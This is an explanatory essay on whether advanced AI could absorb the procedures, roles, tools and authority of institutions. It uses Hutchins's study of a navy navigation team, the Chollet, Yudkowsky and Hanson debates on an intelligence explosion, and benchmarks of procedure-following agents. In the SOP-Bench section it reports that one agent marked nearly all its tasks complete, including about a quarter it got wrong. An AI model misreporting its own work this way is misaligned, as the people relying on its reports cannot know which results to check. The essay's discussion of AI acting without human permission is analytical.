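# Can advanced AI absorb the roles, tools and procedures of institutions?

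## The skeptical argument from ships, teams and institutions

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems improving AI systems. In the usual picture, people build a system slightly better than themselves at designing AI, that system designs a better one, and repeating this soon produces systems far more capable than people.

Whether an intelligence explosion could happen depends partly on how much individual minds contribute when people solve hard problems. If they contribute most, a much better artificial mind should be able to achieve a lot. Some skeptics think other things contribute more. Laboratories, hospitals, navies and software companies rely on teams, instruments, records and rules built up over generations, and no member could do the same work alone. A better mind would still need these. Proponents of the intelligence explosion reply that AI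 could take over these too, by learning the procedures, filling the posts with copies of itself and running the software. Judging that reply requires knowing what each part of an institution contributes, and the bridge of a warship is an unusually well-described example.

The case belongs to the study of distributed cognition, the view that a group of people and their tools can think as one system, with abilities no member has alone. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins (1995), in *Cognition in the Wild*, developed the view from fieldwork he began in 1984, as a civilian psychologist at a US Navy research center in San Diego. He set out to study how individual sailors think at work, but after his first period at sea he decided to study the navigation team instead. He calls the book's main ship by a pseudonym, the USS *Palau*.

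### One position fix

One person navigates for most of a voyage. Seifert and Hutchins explain in *Learning from Error* that a team takes over when the ship enters or leaves port, or otherwise has little room to maneuver, because the computation may then be more than one person can do. The team has up to ten members, and University of St Andrews' *Career Trajectory Through Different Roles* places them in four connected areas: the charthouse, the pilothouse and a sighting station on each side of the ship.

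Their job is to produce a fix, a mark on the chart showing where the ship was at a given moment. If a lighthouse lies exactly northeast of the ship, the ship is somewhere on a line running southwest from the lighthouse. Sighting a second landmark gives a second line, and the ship is where the two cross. The team always sights a third landmark, for a reason explained below.

In *Review Symposium*, a set of reviews of the book, Keller and Bazerman (1996) follow the cycle from station to station. A voice on the intercom announces when to take the bearings. On each side of the ship, a sailor finds an assigned landmark and sights it through an alidade, a telescopic sight with a scale that shows compass bearings from the ship's gyrocompass. The sailor reports the bearing over the telephone circuit, taking care not to talk over anyone else. On the bridge, a recorder writes the number in the bearing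 log and repeats it aloud. The plotter, standing next to the recorder, draws each bearing as a line on the chart, and the three lines form a small triangle around the ship's position. Meanwhile, another sailor measures the depth of the water, and others watch the radar and satellite readings for comparison. The navigator and an assistant supervise, interpret the chart and give orders to the helmsman. The cycle starts again about three minutes later.

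In *Do socio-technical systems cognise?*, the philosopher Olle Blomberg quotes an earlier paper in which Hutchins writes that each step "is a trivial task for the person who performs it" and that the steps, done in the right order, make up the computation of the ship's position.

Part of the computation happens outside anyone's head. The plotter uses a hoey, a half-disc of celluloid with a jointed arm. As *Hoey Position Plotter* explains, the hoey's markings let the user set the arm to any bearing without a mental calculation. The user lines up an edge instead. The chart holds the results of surveys that other people finished long before. Hutchins insists that such tools replace the task with a different one that people are good at, rather than amplifying a person's abilities.

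So nobody performs the whole computation, partly because one person cannot be on both sides of the ship and at the chart table within the same few seconds. The team members also handle the same number differently. Seifert and Hutchins write that a bearing may be no more than three digits on a scale to the sailor at the alidade, but the plotter has to treat it as a direction in space. Senior members know every job on the team because they have done it, but even they never see the whole process at once.

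The arrangement also catches mistakes, which is why there is a third line. Two lines will cross somewhere even if one of them is wrong. If three lines don't nearly meet, they form a large triangle, and the plotter can see that something is wrong. Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high rates of error on the ships they observed, but the teams detected and corrected virtually all of the errors before they left the bridge. Promotion helps with this because sailors start by taking sightings and later move on to plotting, so the person who receives a bad bearing has usually done the job that produced it and can guess what went wrong.

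It is hard to tell from one book how typical the *Palau* was. A mariner commenting on the forum thread *The Technology of Team Navigation* says that from 1972 to 1987 he saw the work done on US Navy bridges as Hutchins describes it. He adds that a separate team plotted the ship's position by radar at the same time, for comparison and as a backup in case visibility dropped.

### Does the team think?

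Blomberg separates several claims that readers of Hutchins tend to conflate. One is that a team with its tools is a computational system, in which people and devices create representations, such as a number in a log or a line on a chart, then transform them and pass them on. A bolder claim is that the team as a whole is a kind of agent, which can itself perceive, remember and reason. Hutchins writes about the team this way, crediting it with memory, error detection and even confirmation bias, and he says he does not mean this metaphorically.

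Most of the philosophers in Blomberg's survey accept that the ship's navigation team performs computation but resist calling it an agent. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa would call what happens on the bridge "naturally occurring computation" and reserve the word "cognition" for what happens in brains. Robert Rupert argues that a group mind would need its own mental representations, and that a pencil line on a chart doesn't qualify because it is a conventional mark that prompts a thought in whoever looks at it. Ronald Giere accepts calling the team a cognitive system, as a technical term for anything that produces knowledge, but he thinks only the plotter and perhaps one or two others know where the ship is.

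It is also hard to say where such a system would begin and end. As Blomberg reads him, Hutchins draws the boundary where the density of interaction drops sharply. But the telephone line between the sighting stations and the chart table carries little besides landmarks and bearings, so by this test the team looks more like several systems than one. Blomberg leaves the question of agency open, but tentatively suggests that talk of a group agent would make sense if a team computed with representations that were not representations for any of its members.

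Button (1997), in *Book Review*, doubts that the cognitive vocabulary adds anything. He says the description of what the sailors do would be just as convincing without it.

That objection is serious for Hutchins's program in cognitive science, but it doesn't weaken the skeptic's case about AI. Even if Button is right and the bridge is simply a place where people work together with tools, the fix still depends on people and devices outside the plotter's head. Rupert himself defends a weaker view of this kind, that thinking depends very heavily on outside props but does not include them. A genius at the chart table would not make the bearings coming down the telephone any more accurate. The genius might notice sooner that a triangle is too large, but someone would still have to look at the tower again. The skeptical argument needs only this dependence of problem-solving on something outside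 the solver, referred to from here on as embeddedness.

The weaker claim, that the supports are only things a thinker depends on, leaves open whether a different kind of thinker could supply them for itself, so each support has to be considered separately. One navigator is enough on the open sea, but a ship in harbor needs a team because more work has to happen at once than one person can do. A machine with a camera on each side of the ship would have different limits. In a line that the sociologist of science Bruno Latour quotes in the same symposium as Keller and Bazerman, Hutchins says it is "possible" that some functions of a group can never move inside any individual, but he does not claim to have found one.

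### From the bridge to the intelligence explosion

A navigation team applies a method that everyone on it can learn, but improving AI means finding methods that nobody has yet, so the lesson may not carry over. Latour anticipated the objection that what is true of "mere" quartermasters may not be true of a Galileo. He answers that historians of science have found much the same pattern there, and that major discoveries belong to whole scientific subcultures with their equipment. He asserts this in a book review without arguing it at length, so it serves only as a pointer to other people's research. Against this, Blomberg reports Victor Kaptelinin and Bonnie Nardi's view that distributed cognition suits highly structured systems with a clear overall goal. Bringing a ship into harbor is a very clear goal, and research often lacks one.

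François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made the general argument in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes the essay passage by passage.

Chollet argues that intelligence is situational, always part of a broader system that includes a body, an environment and an upbringing. He thinks people who believe in an intelligence explosion imagine a "brain in jar" that someone could improve on its own. An octopus's intelligence is suited to an octopus's life, he argues, and a newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive past a few days. He also says that children who grow up outside human culture do not develop human intelligence. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats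 chance across all possible problems. The theorem is weak support, because "all possible problems" includes worlds without any pattern, and nobody has to navigate such a world. His point about upbringing is stronger, because it shows that a capable brain needs a great deal from outside. But it doesn't show exactly how much, or how long a different kind of learner would take to get it.

He then argues that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck to our intelligence". A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have learned one language with fewer than 5,000 words and would never have seen writing. Today's most gifted people do not usually solve the great outstanding problems or gain control over their circumstances in proportion to their gifts. This evidence covers only the range of human minds.

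The most important premise here is that human intelligence lies largely outside individual brains, in books, computers, mathematics, science and the internet. On this view, individual brains are "modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves". This is close to what Hutchins saw on the ship's bridge, but on the scale of a civilization.

From there Chollet argues that no single person could build an AI more intelligent than a human being. If one is ever built, civilization will have built it, through the work of countless people over a long time. He concludes that no single AI could build a better one either. In his view, civilization has always been improving its own problem-solving at a roughly linear pace, and better brains would join that process without changing its character. In the AI Podcast interview clip *François Chollet*, he grants that recursive self-improvement is real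 and that one can speed up any problem-solving process. But he argues that this does not lead to an explosion, because no system exists in isolation, and improving one part turns another into the bottleneck.

As evidence for the linear pace, he says that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. That comparison depends on how important he judges various discoveries to be, and someone else could judge them differently. The bottleneck point does not depend on the comparison, since a ship's team would still have to wait for the bearings even if its plotter became ten times faster.

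But the conclusion that a better brain alone gains little doesn't cover an AI that also takes over the tools and roles around it. Chollet compares one AI with one person, and so assumes that the AI joins the crew as a single extra member, while people still run the instruments, fill the other posts and give the orders. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the reply for MIRI, rejects that comparison because a machine could have its cognitive tools built in. Much of the disagreement between skeptics and proponents is about which of these supports a machine could take over.

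### Six forms of embeddedness and four ways to deal with them

"Institution" is too large a word to test anything against. The bridge of the *Palau* suggests a division into six kinds of outside support.

| Form | What the solver depends on | On the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Written procedures | Instructions that someone has set down in advance | Navy regulations and manuals for taking a fix |
| Unwritten practice | Ways of working that people follow but have not written down, or cannot | Habits local to one vessel; noticing a shipmate's slip |
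| Roles | Positions, each with its own task, information and permissions | Bearing taker, recorder, plotter, navigator |
| Instruments and records | Artifacts, meaning made objects that carry part of the work | Alidade, hoey, chart, bearing log |
| Authority and trust | Someone's recognized right to act, and other people's readiness to rely on the result | The officer who answers for the ship's movements |
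| Feedback from the world | Results that nobody on the team can decide by agreement | The measured depth of the water |

Unwritten practice is the hardest of these to see. The know-how in it is usually called tacit knowledge, and Seifert and Hutchins recorded a small example of one person passing it to another. At noon, with the ship directly west of the harbor entrance, someone asked a novice how much farther west it could go and still be back by 1600. He measured how far the ship travels in an hour and marked off four such lengths from the harbor. A more experienced quartermaster saw at once that he had left out the time it would take to get there. The right method is to subtract the time needed to return from the present position from the four hours, then sail west for half of what is left. At ten knots and ten miles out (figures invented for illustration), the ship could sail west for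 another hour and a half, to a point 25 miles from the entrance; the novice's mark would have been at 40. This rule can be written down, and a textbook may well have it, but the quartermaster could also see which easier problem the novice was solving by mistake, and so knew what to say to him.

Some working practices develop without anyone designing them. In *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, Hutchins (1991) found that after a sudden change in a team's circumstances, a new, unplanned division of labor emerged as each person adjusted to what their own part of the task seemed to require. He concludes that the organization discovered the solution before any of its members did. If he is right, a complete record of what the members knew at the time would not have included the solution.

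Authority differs from the other forms because skill does not confer it. A sailor may plot a perfect fix and still have no right to turn the ship. Standing, the recognized right to act in a role, comes from other people, as does trust. Every three minutes, the plotter has to trust a bearing taker at the other end of a telephone line.

Here, an AI system absorbs one of these functions when it takes the function over and no longer depends on people for it. It can do this in three ways. One is to *internalize* a procedure, which means learning it in training and then following it without being shown it. Keller and Bazerman describe experienced navigators doing something similar when they take charts and lines of motion into a bodily sense of the ship and can feel that there is an error somewhere in the readings. A model would do the equivalent if it learned from manuals and old bearing logs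 how to plot a fix, and then plotted one without a manual.

*Instantiating* a role means giving a copy of a model the task, information and permissions of one position. One copy might serve as recorder, with access to the telephone circuit and permission to write in the log, and another as plotter, with access to the chart. The copies could do different jobs despite having identical abilities, because they would have different information and permissions.

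A system can also operate a tool or record that stays outside it. A model that reads the gyrocompass and writes in the bearing log removes the need for a person to do those tasks, but it still depends on the gyrocompass. If the gyrocompass fails, the model loses the heading, just as the crew would. Whether the model has absorbed the function depends on who repairs the gyrocompass.

The remaining possibility is to *bypass* the institution by reaching its result without reproducing its procedure. Micronesian navigators find their way between islands without charts or instruments. They watch neighboring islands against the moving stars, and when there is no island to watch, they imagine one. A satellite receiver also makes the landmarks, the telephone and the plotter unnecessary, but it depends on satellites that other people must maintain.

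## The general reply that outside supports can be brought inside

Yudkowsky says his reply for MIRI only tests Chollet's reasoning and doesn't make the whole case for an intelligence explosion. But four of its arguments together amount to a general answer to the argument from embeddedness, which is that an artificial mind could learn, rebuild or contain whatever a human mind gets from outside.

### Civilization had no teacher

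In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky uses an analogy with eyesight to answer Chollet's point about children who grew up outside human culture. The part of the brain that handles vision develops poorly in a child who never sees, but that doesn't mean the ability to see is in the scenery. Light was always present as humans evolved, so a visual system that could develop in the dark had no advantage. Other people were always present too, so what happened to these children doesn't show how much of human intelligence comes from culture, or whether an engineer could build that part in.

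Yudkowsky writes that civilization taught itself and that "we didn't learn from aliens". At some point people worked out everything in a navy's manuals with nobody to copy from, so minds that start without that knowledge can produce it.

This shows that absorption is possible, but not that it is fast. People took thousands of years, and they learned from events such as failed crops and sunken ships as well as from each other. On speed, Yudkowsky argues separately that a learner may need some experience but not much. He is right that Chollet never shows that a learner needs a lot, but Yudkowsky doesn't show that a little is enough.

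Yudkowsky uses a mathematical example to argue that a general learner can soon catch up with a specialist. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if a coin of unknown bias has landed heads M times and tails N times, the probability of heads on the next flip is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). Before any flips this is one half, and after four heads and no tails the estimated probability of tails is one in six. If the coin really lands heads 73 percent of the time, the estimate for heads reaches about three quarters within the first dozen flips and is close to 73 percent after a couple of hundred. A specialist who knew the bias from the start would do only slightly better overall.

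But even a brilliant learner has to wait for the flips. After 200 of them, the estimate will typically still be off by about three percentage points, and a cleverer statistician with the same data and no other clues could do little better. If each flip is a yearly harvest, 200 flips take two centuries. An AI could skip much of that wait by reading records of past harvests, and it might design more informative experiments, but it would still have to wait for results that nobody has yet.

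### What AlphaGo Zero could do without

Human Go players learn from recorded games and from stronger players. Yudkowsky doubts that even the most talented person could beat a professional of the lowest rank after inventing the art of the game alone. The program AlphaGo internalized this human tradition by starting from a large store of human games. AlphaGo Zero bypassed the tradition. According to the MIRI reply, it came less than two years later, started with no human games and played against itself, and within three days it was far better than any human.

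AlphaGo Zero is the best evidence in the reply. No gifted person could have done what it did, so Chollet can't infer the limits of any mind from the modest achievements of gifted people. It is also a counterexample to the general rule that no single system can get much further on a problem than civilization has. Yudkowsky then asks why a more general "AGI Zero" couldn't overtake people at reasoning or scientific investigation in the same way. He says there may be a counterargument, but he hasn't seen one.

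The rules of Go never change, and a computer can work out what follows from any move using them alone. The rules also determine exactly who won, with almost no computation, so a Go program can check after every game whether its play was good enough.

A program could practice steering a ship into a harbor in a simulator for three days. But someone would have to measure the real depth of the water for the simulator, because practice can't reveal it. In a hospital, a trial takes as long as the patients take to recover, and doctors may disagree about what counts as recovery.

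Other work resembles Go to varying degrees. Writing a mathematical proof that a computer can check is much like playing Go, and so is writing software that has good tests. AI research is only partly like Go. A program can score a model on a test in minutes, but people may still disagree about whether the test measures anything useful. Self-play can replace an institution's accumulated experience where someone can build a program that scores the work quickly and accurately, but working out what to score is often a large part of what the institution does.

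### Kasparov versus the World

The third argument is that people combine poorly. Brains can exchange ideas only through slow speech, and every newborn has to learn everything from scratch, whereas knowledge in software can be copied. Yudkowsky's example in the MIRI reply is the 1999 chess game in which world champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people, who coordinated on an online forum under four strong players. Yudkowsky concludes that one brain can beat thousands of brains combined.

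The record of the game is less one-sided. Marko and Haworth (1999), in *The Kasparov-World Match*, report that it ran from June 21 to October 22. Four coaches aged 14 to 19 each recommended a move, and the public voted. About three million people visited the site, and the number voting rose to about 5,000. Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, gives a total of roughly 50,000 voters over the whole game. But Marko and Haworth say that the regular analysis came from a core of 10 to 20 people, and that 90 to 95 percent of voters saw only the coaches' suggestions. Most of the people in Yudkowsky's comparison were therefore choosing from a short list of moves.

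Nielsen says that Kasparov also had help from other excellent players and strong chess programs, and that he read much of the World Team's public discussion. The game was closer to a contest between two small groups with computers, one of which could read the other's plans.

It was also a close game. On move 10 the team surprised Kasparov with a new queen move, found by Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion and one of the coaches. Krush and Regan (1999), in *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*, quote him calling it "A great move, an important contribution to chess". They also report the moderator's remark that Kasparov felt he was fighting for a draw, although Krush doubts that he was ever worse off. According to Marko and Haworth, analysis after the game suggested that the team could still have drawn on move 54. The move it chose lost in theory, but the forced win took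 83 moves, and Kasparov missed it in his first analysis after the game. He called the game "the greatest game in the history of chess", and said he had put more energy into it than into any other.

Nielsen concludes that the team played better than any of its members could have alone, which is almost the opposite of Yudkowsky's lesson. The former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten an earlier online crowd, and Nielsen attributes the difference to coordination. Krush collected ideas from the forum and from grandmasters in a public tree of possible moves and replies, so people didn't waste time on lines that others had already refuted. The team followed her recommendation on every move from the 10th to the 50th. One reader of Nielsen's essay credits a few strong players rather than the crowd. But this reader would bet on three grandmasters clearly weaker than Kasparov to beat him if they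 could analyze together at a move a day, so even on this view a group can be better than its best member.

The end of the game does give Yudkowsky some support. Marko and Haworth report that the vote went narrowly against the forum's choice on moves 51 and 52. On move 58 an email failure delayed Krush's recommendation, and the voters picked a move that the forum's analysts already knew would lose quickly. The analysts' knowledge didn't reach the voters, a problem that copies of an AI with better links between them might avoid.

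Some of the trouble had nothing to do with slow speech. Physics Today's *Reinventing Discovery* blames a compromised voting system for move 51. Marko and Haworth find the ballot-stuffers' claims plausible. Microsoft, which hosted the game, said ballot-stuffing was impossible until one participant showed he could supply 5 percent of a vote by himself. Faster communication doesn't settle who has the right to vote. Chess also suits a single mind because one person can see the whole board, whereas the *Palau*'s team had to look from both sides of the ship at once.

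### Tools inside the machine

In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky asks why, if human intelligence is largely in our tools, that should slow down an AI with a continuous, high-bandwidth connection to its own tools. People, by contrast, have to use a computer through their eyes and fingers.

The reply is convincing for tools that store or transform information. A program could take in a whole bearing log at once, and it could do without the hoey because the calculation is easy for a computer. Some tools support only human thinking, so an AI may not have to absorb them.

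The argument is weaker for instruments that bring in new facts. A faster connection to a depth gauge delivers the reading sooner, but provides no information about water the ship hasn't reached. Yudkowsky accepts a similar limit when he imagines AI researchers whose brains run much faster than ours. He expects their research to speed up, but by less than their brains do, because they would have to rely on smaller and quicker experiments.

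He argues that smart agents generally find ways around bottlenecks, which is why the world economy kept growing when some input ran short. He suggests that an AI that could design proteins to order might build its own biology and machinery and need little from the human economy. But this assumes the AI already has the ability it would need to get around the bottleneck. And when people got around shortages in the past, they usually did it through trade and many separate inventions.

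### Hanson's case for many small innovations

The economist Robin Hanson had already made that point to Yudkowsky in a 2008 blog debate, republished in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Yudkowsky was arguing that one AI could improve itself until it was far ahead of everything else. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his definition of this process as a "fast, local increase in capability" over weeks or hours.

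Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The team was years ahead of everyone else, in a technology unusually suited to improving itself. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson says the tools don't seem to have made the team radically productive, even at making tools. He thinks most tools need a few key ideas and then "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

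Hanson had applied the same reasoning to single minds two years earlier, in *Two draft papers*. He observes that people can share ideas within their own heads far more easily than with others. Yet most innovation comes from ideas that people share with each other, because any one person produces so little compared with the whole economy. So for an AI to escape its dependence on others, its advantage in sharing ideas internally "would have to be enormous".

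In the debate, Hanson also asked how many deep insights a runaway project would need. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and he thought even that would be far too little. He saw no evidence of such a series of insights in AI research. He still held this view in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, where he expected intelligence to improve through "lots of little things", as industry does, but said he would like to see examples of big, lumpy innovations.

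Yudkowsky replied that Hanson treats AIs as "little black boxes" that resemble people but cost less, and never considers making the mind inside larger, faster or better designed. Hanson and Yudkowsky record his argument that such changes are worth more than adding more minds. A chimpanzee's brain is a quarter the volume of a human's, but four chimpanzees don't equal one person. He thought Engelbart's case differed partly in how quickly a system's output helps improve the system itself, since better software didn't give Engelbart's engineers better brains.

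He also pointed out that Hanson's argument is about one AI project outrunning the others. Showing that AIs as a group wouldn't outrun people is much harder, and Hanson had granted that the AI sector as a whole might grow very quickly. Hanson's argument requires a large community to produce thousands of small insights, but its members need not be human. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who agrees with parts of Chollet's essay, also accepts that simulating people of average ability, in greater numbers and at higher speed, would accelerate science.

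But Hanson's community includes users, and if those users are people, their complaints and suggestions arrive at human speed. He also told Yudkowsky that AIs would need institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and so would have a reason to preserve existing ones. On that view, AIs would depend on some institutions even if people did none of the work.

### What remains to be shown for each support

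Yudkowsky's four arguments are about what a mind can know and do, so none of them deals directly with authority. They make it more plausible that AI could absorb the other five forms of support, but they don't show that this has happened or how long it would take.

| Form of support | What the general reply leaves to be shown |
|---|---|
| Written procedures | That a model trained on the manuals picks the right procedure and follows it, even in cases the manuals don't cover |
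| Unwritten practice | That the know-how has left enough traces for a model to learn it, or that a model can practice against a reliable score |
| Roles | That copies in different posts catch one another's mistakes, although they all had the same training |
| Instruments and records | That software can operate the equipment, and that something other than a person can repair it |
| Authority and trust | That people or courts would let an AI act in the role, or that it could reach the result without their permission |
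| Feedback from the world | That the results it needs are already on record, or that it can get new ones quickly |

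## Learning written procedures

Written procedures look like the easiest part of an institution for an AI to absorb, because people have already put them into words. Large language models are programs trained on enormous amounts of text, including much of the written material that institutions rely on, such as manuals, laws, meeting minutes and the code of public software projects. Proponents of the intelligence explosion infer that the models have learned the procedures as well as the text.

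### What predicting text rewards

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model sees the beginning of a text and gives every possible next token a probability. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce a quantity called the loss:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

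Here θ stands for the weights, xₜ is the token at position t, and p_θ is the probability the model gave this token, given the tokens before it. A token adds almost nothing to the loss if its probability was near 1, and a lot if its probability was very low.

Suppose a ship's manual contains this procedure: "Take three bearings. If the triangle is wider than 100 yards, take them again. Otherwise mark the fix, then tell the navigator." The ship's log has thousands of entries like "Triangle 40 yards. Fix marked. Navigator told" and "Triangle 250 yards. Bearings retaken." In four out of five entries, the triangle is no wider than 100 yards.

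For simplicity, this example treats each phrase as one token. A model that has learned only how common the phrases are will give "Fix marked" a probability of 0.8 and "Bearings retaken" a probability of 0.2, whatever the width. Its average loss at that point is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or about 0.50. A model that uses the width and gives the right phrase a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01. Training therefore pushes the weights toward some computation that connects the width with the next step.

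Learning the order also lowers the loss. A model that had learned that an entry would contain both "Fix marked" and "Navigator told", but not which came first, would give each a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.69. Learning the order brings this loss close to zero.

So a model can learn a procedure's steps and conditions from text that nobody has labeled as a procedure. But the loss rewards predicting what people wrote, whether or not they did the right thing. If the log shows that tired crews often marked the fix despite a wide triangle, a model lowers its loss by predicting that they will do so again. If the log contains no triangles between 80 and 150 yards, it is consistent with a limit of either 90 or 100 yards, and only the manual shows which is correct. A rule that applies once in 100,000 entries barely changes the average loss, even though it may be the rule a crew needs when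 the ship is about to run aground.

A model that can predict an entry in a navigation log may still be unable to take a bearing. Developers usually have to train a model further and give it software to act through before it can carry out a procedure.

### Tracing answers back to documents

A model could also reduce its loss by memorizing cases, which would be of little use for new ones. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Laura Ruis and colleagues looked for evidence of which kind of learning had occurred. They took a set of answers from two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, and estimated how much each document in a 2.5-billion-token sample of the pretraining text had influenced each answer.

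The influential documents for factual questions differed from question to question and often contained the answer. Simple math problems of the same type tended to share influential documents. These usually didn't contain the answer, but many showed how to solve such a problem, with formulas or code. This is what one would expect if the models had learned a method from worked examples and applied it to new numbers.

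This early result comes from models that are small by today's standards. The influence scores are estimates, since nobody retrained the models without the documents in question. Solving a short math problem is also very different from following an institutional procedure such as admitting a patient to a hospital.

A later paper, *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), tests models that train on abstract, structured data before they see ordinary language, code or mathematics. It reports that this early stage improves the ordinary pretraining that follows, and that its benefits add to those of ordinary text. Because the experimenters controlled the training data, this is better evidence of cause and effect than tracing influence after training. The procedures here are operations on symbols, though, and don't belong to any organization. The experiment makes it more plausible that models can acquire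 a general ability to work through steps, but it doesn't show how well they have learned the steps in a particular manual.

### Training on one organization's rules

A model cannot have learned a company's private rules from public text, so the rules usually go in the prompt, the text the model receives each time it runs. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that such policy documents can reach about 50,000 tokens in commercial use. The researchers tried to train the rules into the model's weights instead, an approach known as policy internalization.

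The goal was a model that behaves the same way without the policy document as with it. The model receives a short identifier that cues the right set of rules instead of the policy itself. In actual use, another program would choose the identifier for each request, so the model would still depend on that program to determine whose rules apply.

The researchers generated artificial policies, controlling the number of tasks and the depth of the nested conditions ("if this, then check that"). One training method used 1,000 to 30,000 worked examples with the reasoning written out. A second method added an earlier stage, in which a language model sorted the rules by type and wrote training material for each type: paraphrases and questions with answers for facts, examples of good behavior for rules of conduct, and invented cases to work through for conditions. This stage used the next-token loss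 given above.

The combined method shortened the prompt by up to 97.3 percent. The table gives its best scores for Qwen-3-32B, an open model with 32 billion weights, next to the same model's scores when the policy was in the prompt.

| What the model had to do | Policy in the prompt | Policy internalized |
|---|---|---|
| Follow rules with shallow conditions | 82% | 80% |
| Follow rules with deeply nested conditions | 53% | 47% |
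| Follow new rules that override part of the old policy | 53% | 25% |
| Follow a new policy that replaces the old one entirely | 53% | 8% |
| Answer questions about the policy | 76% | 59% |

When the rules stayed the same, internalizing them lowered Qwen-3-32B's score by only a few points. On tasks with deeply nested conditions, an older model, Qwen-2.5-32B, succeeded 1 percent of the time with the policy in its prompt and 85 percent of the time after training. So internalizing a procedure can help a model that is bad at following instructions it has just read.

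But the internalized rules were hard to replace. When Liu and colleagues gave the trained model a new policy, it did far worse than a model that had the policy in its prompt. The score on questions about the policy also fell from 59 percent to 13 percent as the number of worked examples rose from 1,000 to 30,000. The researchers suspect that the model learned solutions to particular tasks from the examples more than it learned the rules.

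The team also tested the method on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. The success rate rose from 26.96 percent with the policy in the prompt to 28.70 percent with the policy internalized. τ-bench's retail section has 115 tasks, and these percentages correspond to 31 and 33 successes out of 115, so the improvement may be just two tasks. All the results come from single training runs on models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models would probably score higher throughout, but a new test would be needed to show whether they stop following old rules more easily.

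Liu and colleagues mention deliberative alignment, a related method that trains models to follow general safety rules, and a parallel project that adds a stage of trial and error to the training and handles policies containing images. They consider long business rules harder than general safety rules because following them takes more reasoning steps.

### Tests with real procedures

An agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, uses a tool and reads the result. A test of procedure-following gives an agent instructions, tools and a case to handle, then checks the outcome.

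*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,411 tasks of this type, built from standard operating procedures in 12 fields, including healthcare, finance and aircraft inspection. Experts drafted each procedure, an AI model revised it and produced the data and simulated tools, and experts checked the results. Amazon Science's own account of the test, also titled *SOP-Bench* (2026), emphasizes that the tasks have known correct answers, so an agent can't earn points merely by giving answers that an automated grader favors.

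The paper's account of flaws in real manuals may be its most instructive part. One patient-registration procedure, from a university health center in Texas, has two separate steps for verifying a patient's insurance but doesn't explain how to verify it or why staff should do so twice. Nandi and colleagues say that such gaps are common, and that they confuse language models but wouldn't trouble a person who knows the field.

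They removed some of these gaps when they built the test. For example, they replaced an instruction to calculate a patient's smoking risk "using preferred methodology" with a choice of never, former or current smoker. The test still deliberately includes irrelevant details, ambiguous thresholds and tools that the task doesn't require. But its scores measure how well agents follow a procedure after experts have made much of it explicit. The best agents got every task right on the patient-intake procedure. Making a procedure explicit is also part of an institution's work, and it draws on undocumented know-how, which the next section covers.

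In the February 2026 version of the paper, Claude 4 Opus had the best average, 72.4 percent, using a method that alternates written reasoning and tool use. The newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 63.3 percent with the same method. The best results in individual fields ranged from 57 to 100 percent. Complexity alone doesn't explain the differences, since one agent got 98 percent on a fraud-detection procedure with 28 steps and 12 decision points. Claude 4 Opus marked nearly all its tasks as complete, including the quarter or so it got wrong, so an institution that relied on the agent's report would not have known which cases to check.

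A correct result can also hide a breach of procedure. An agent might refund the correct amount to the correct customer without first confirming the customer's identity. *SOPBench* (2025), a different test with almost the same name, criticizes earlier tests for measuring whether agents finish a task and neglecting whether they follow the required procedure.

More recent tests combine the two. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes 657 tasks in finance, sales, support and other departments, which models attempt using 40 simulated applications. The main score counts an objective only if the model reached it without breaking any limits the test sets. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) covers multi-step work in business systems where an agent can't undo its actions. This makes the test more like real office work, where an agent can't just try again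 after paying the wrong supplier.

### Success eight times in a row

An average score can make an agent seem more dependable than it is. If an agent succeeds in 90 percent of independent trials, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of eight successes in a row, it would need to succeed in about 98.7 percent of trials.

The calculation assumes that every trial has the same chance of success and that one trial doesn't affect another, but real tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth. Its average is also 90 percent, and so is its chance of passing a randomly chosen task eight times in a row. An institution could fairly easily send the tenth kind of task to someone else. An agent that fails at random one time in ten on every task is harder to work with because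 it might fail on any case.

Researchers have to repeat the same task to distinguish these agents, as Shunyu Yao and colleagues did with τ-bench, a test they introduced in 2024. An agent helps a simulated customer of a shop or an airline while following a written policy, and the test checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state. GPT-4o, then a leading model, passed fewer than half the tasks. Its estimated chance of passing the same retail task eight times in a row was below 25 percent.

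Models have improved a great deal since then. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 passed 98.7 percent of the telecom tasks and 82 percent of the retail tasks in τ²-bench, a successor test. If the trials were independent and equally difficult, GPT-5.2 would succeed eight times in a row about 90 percent of the time in telecom but only about 20 percent of the time in retail. A high score on one set of rules therefore doesn't establish that a model can follow rules in general.

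These tests rarely measure how often a trained employee would fail. Seifert and Hutchins observed a team of sailors who made many errors but caught almost all of them. So an agent that fails 10 percent of the time could still be useful in an organization that notices the failures.

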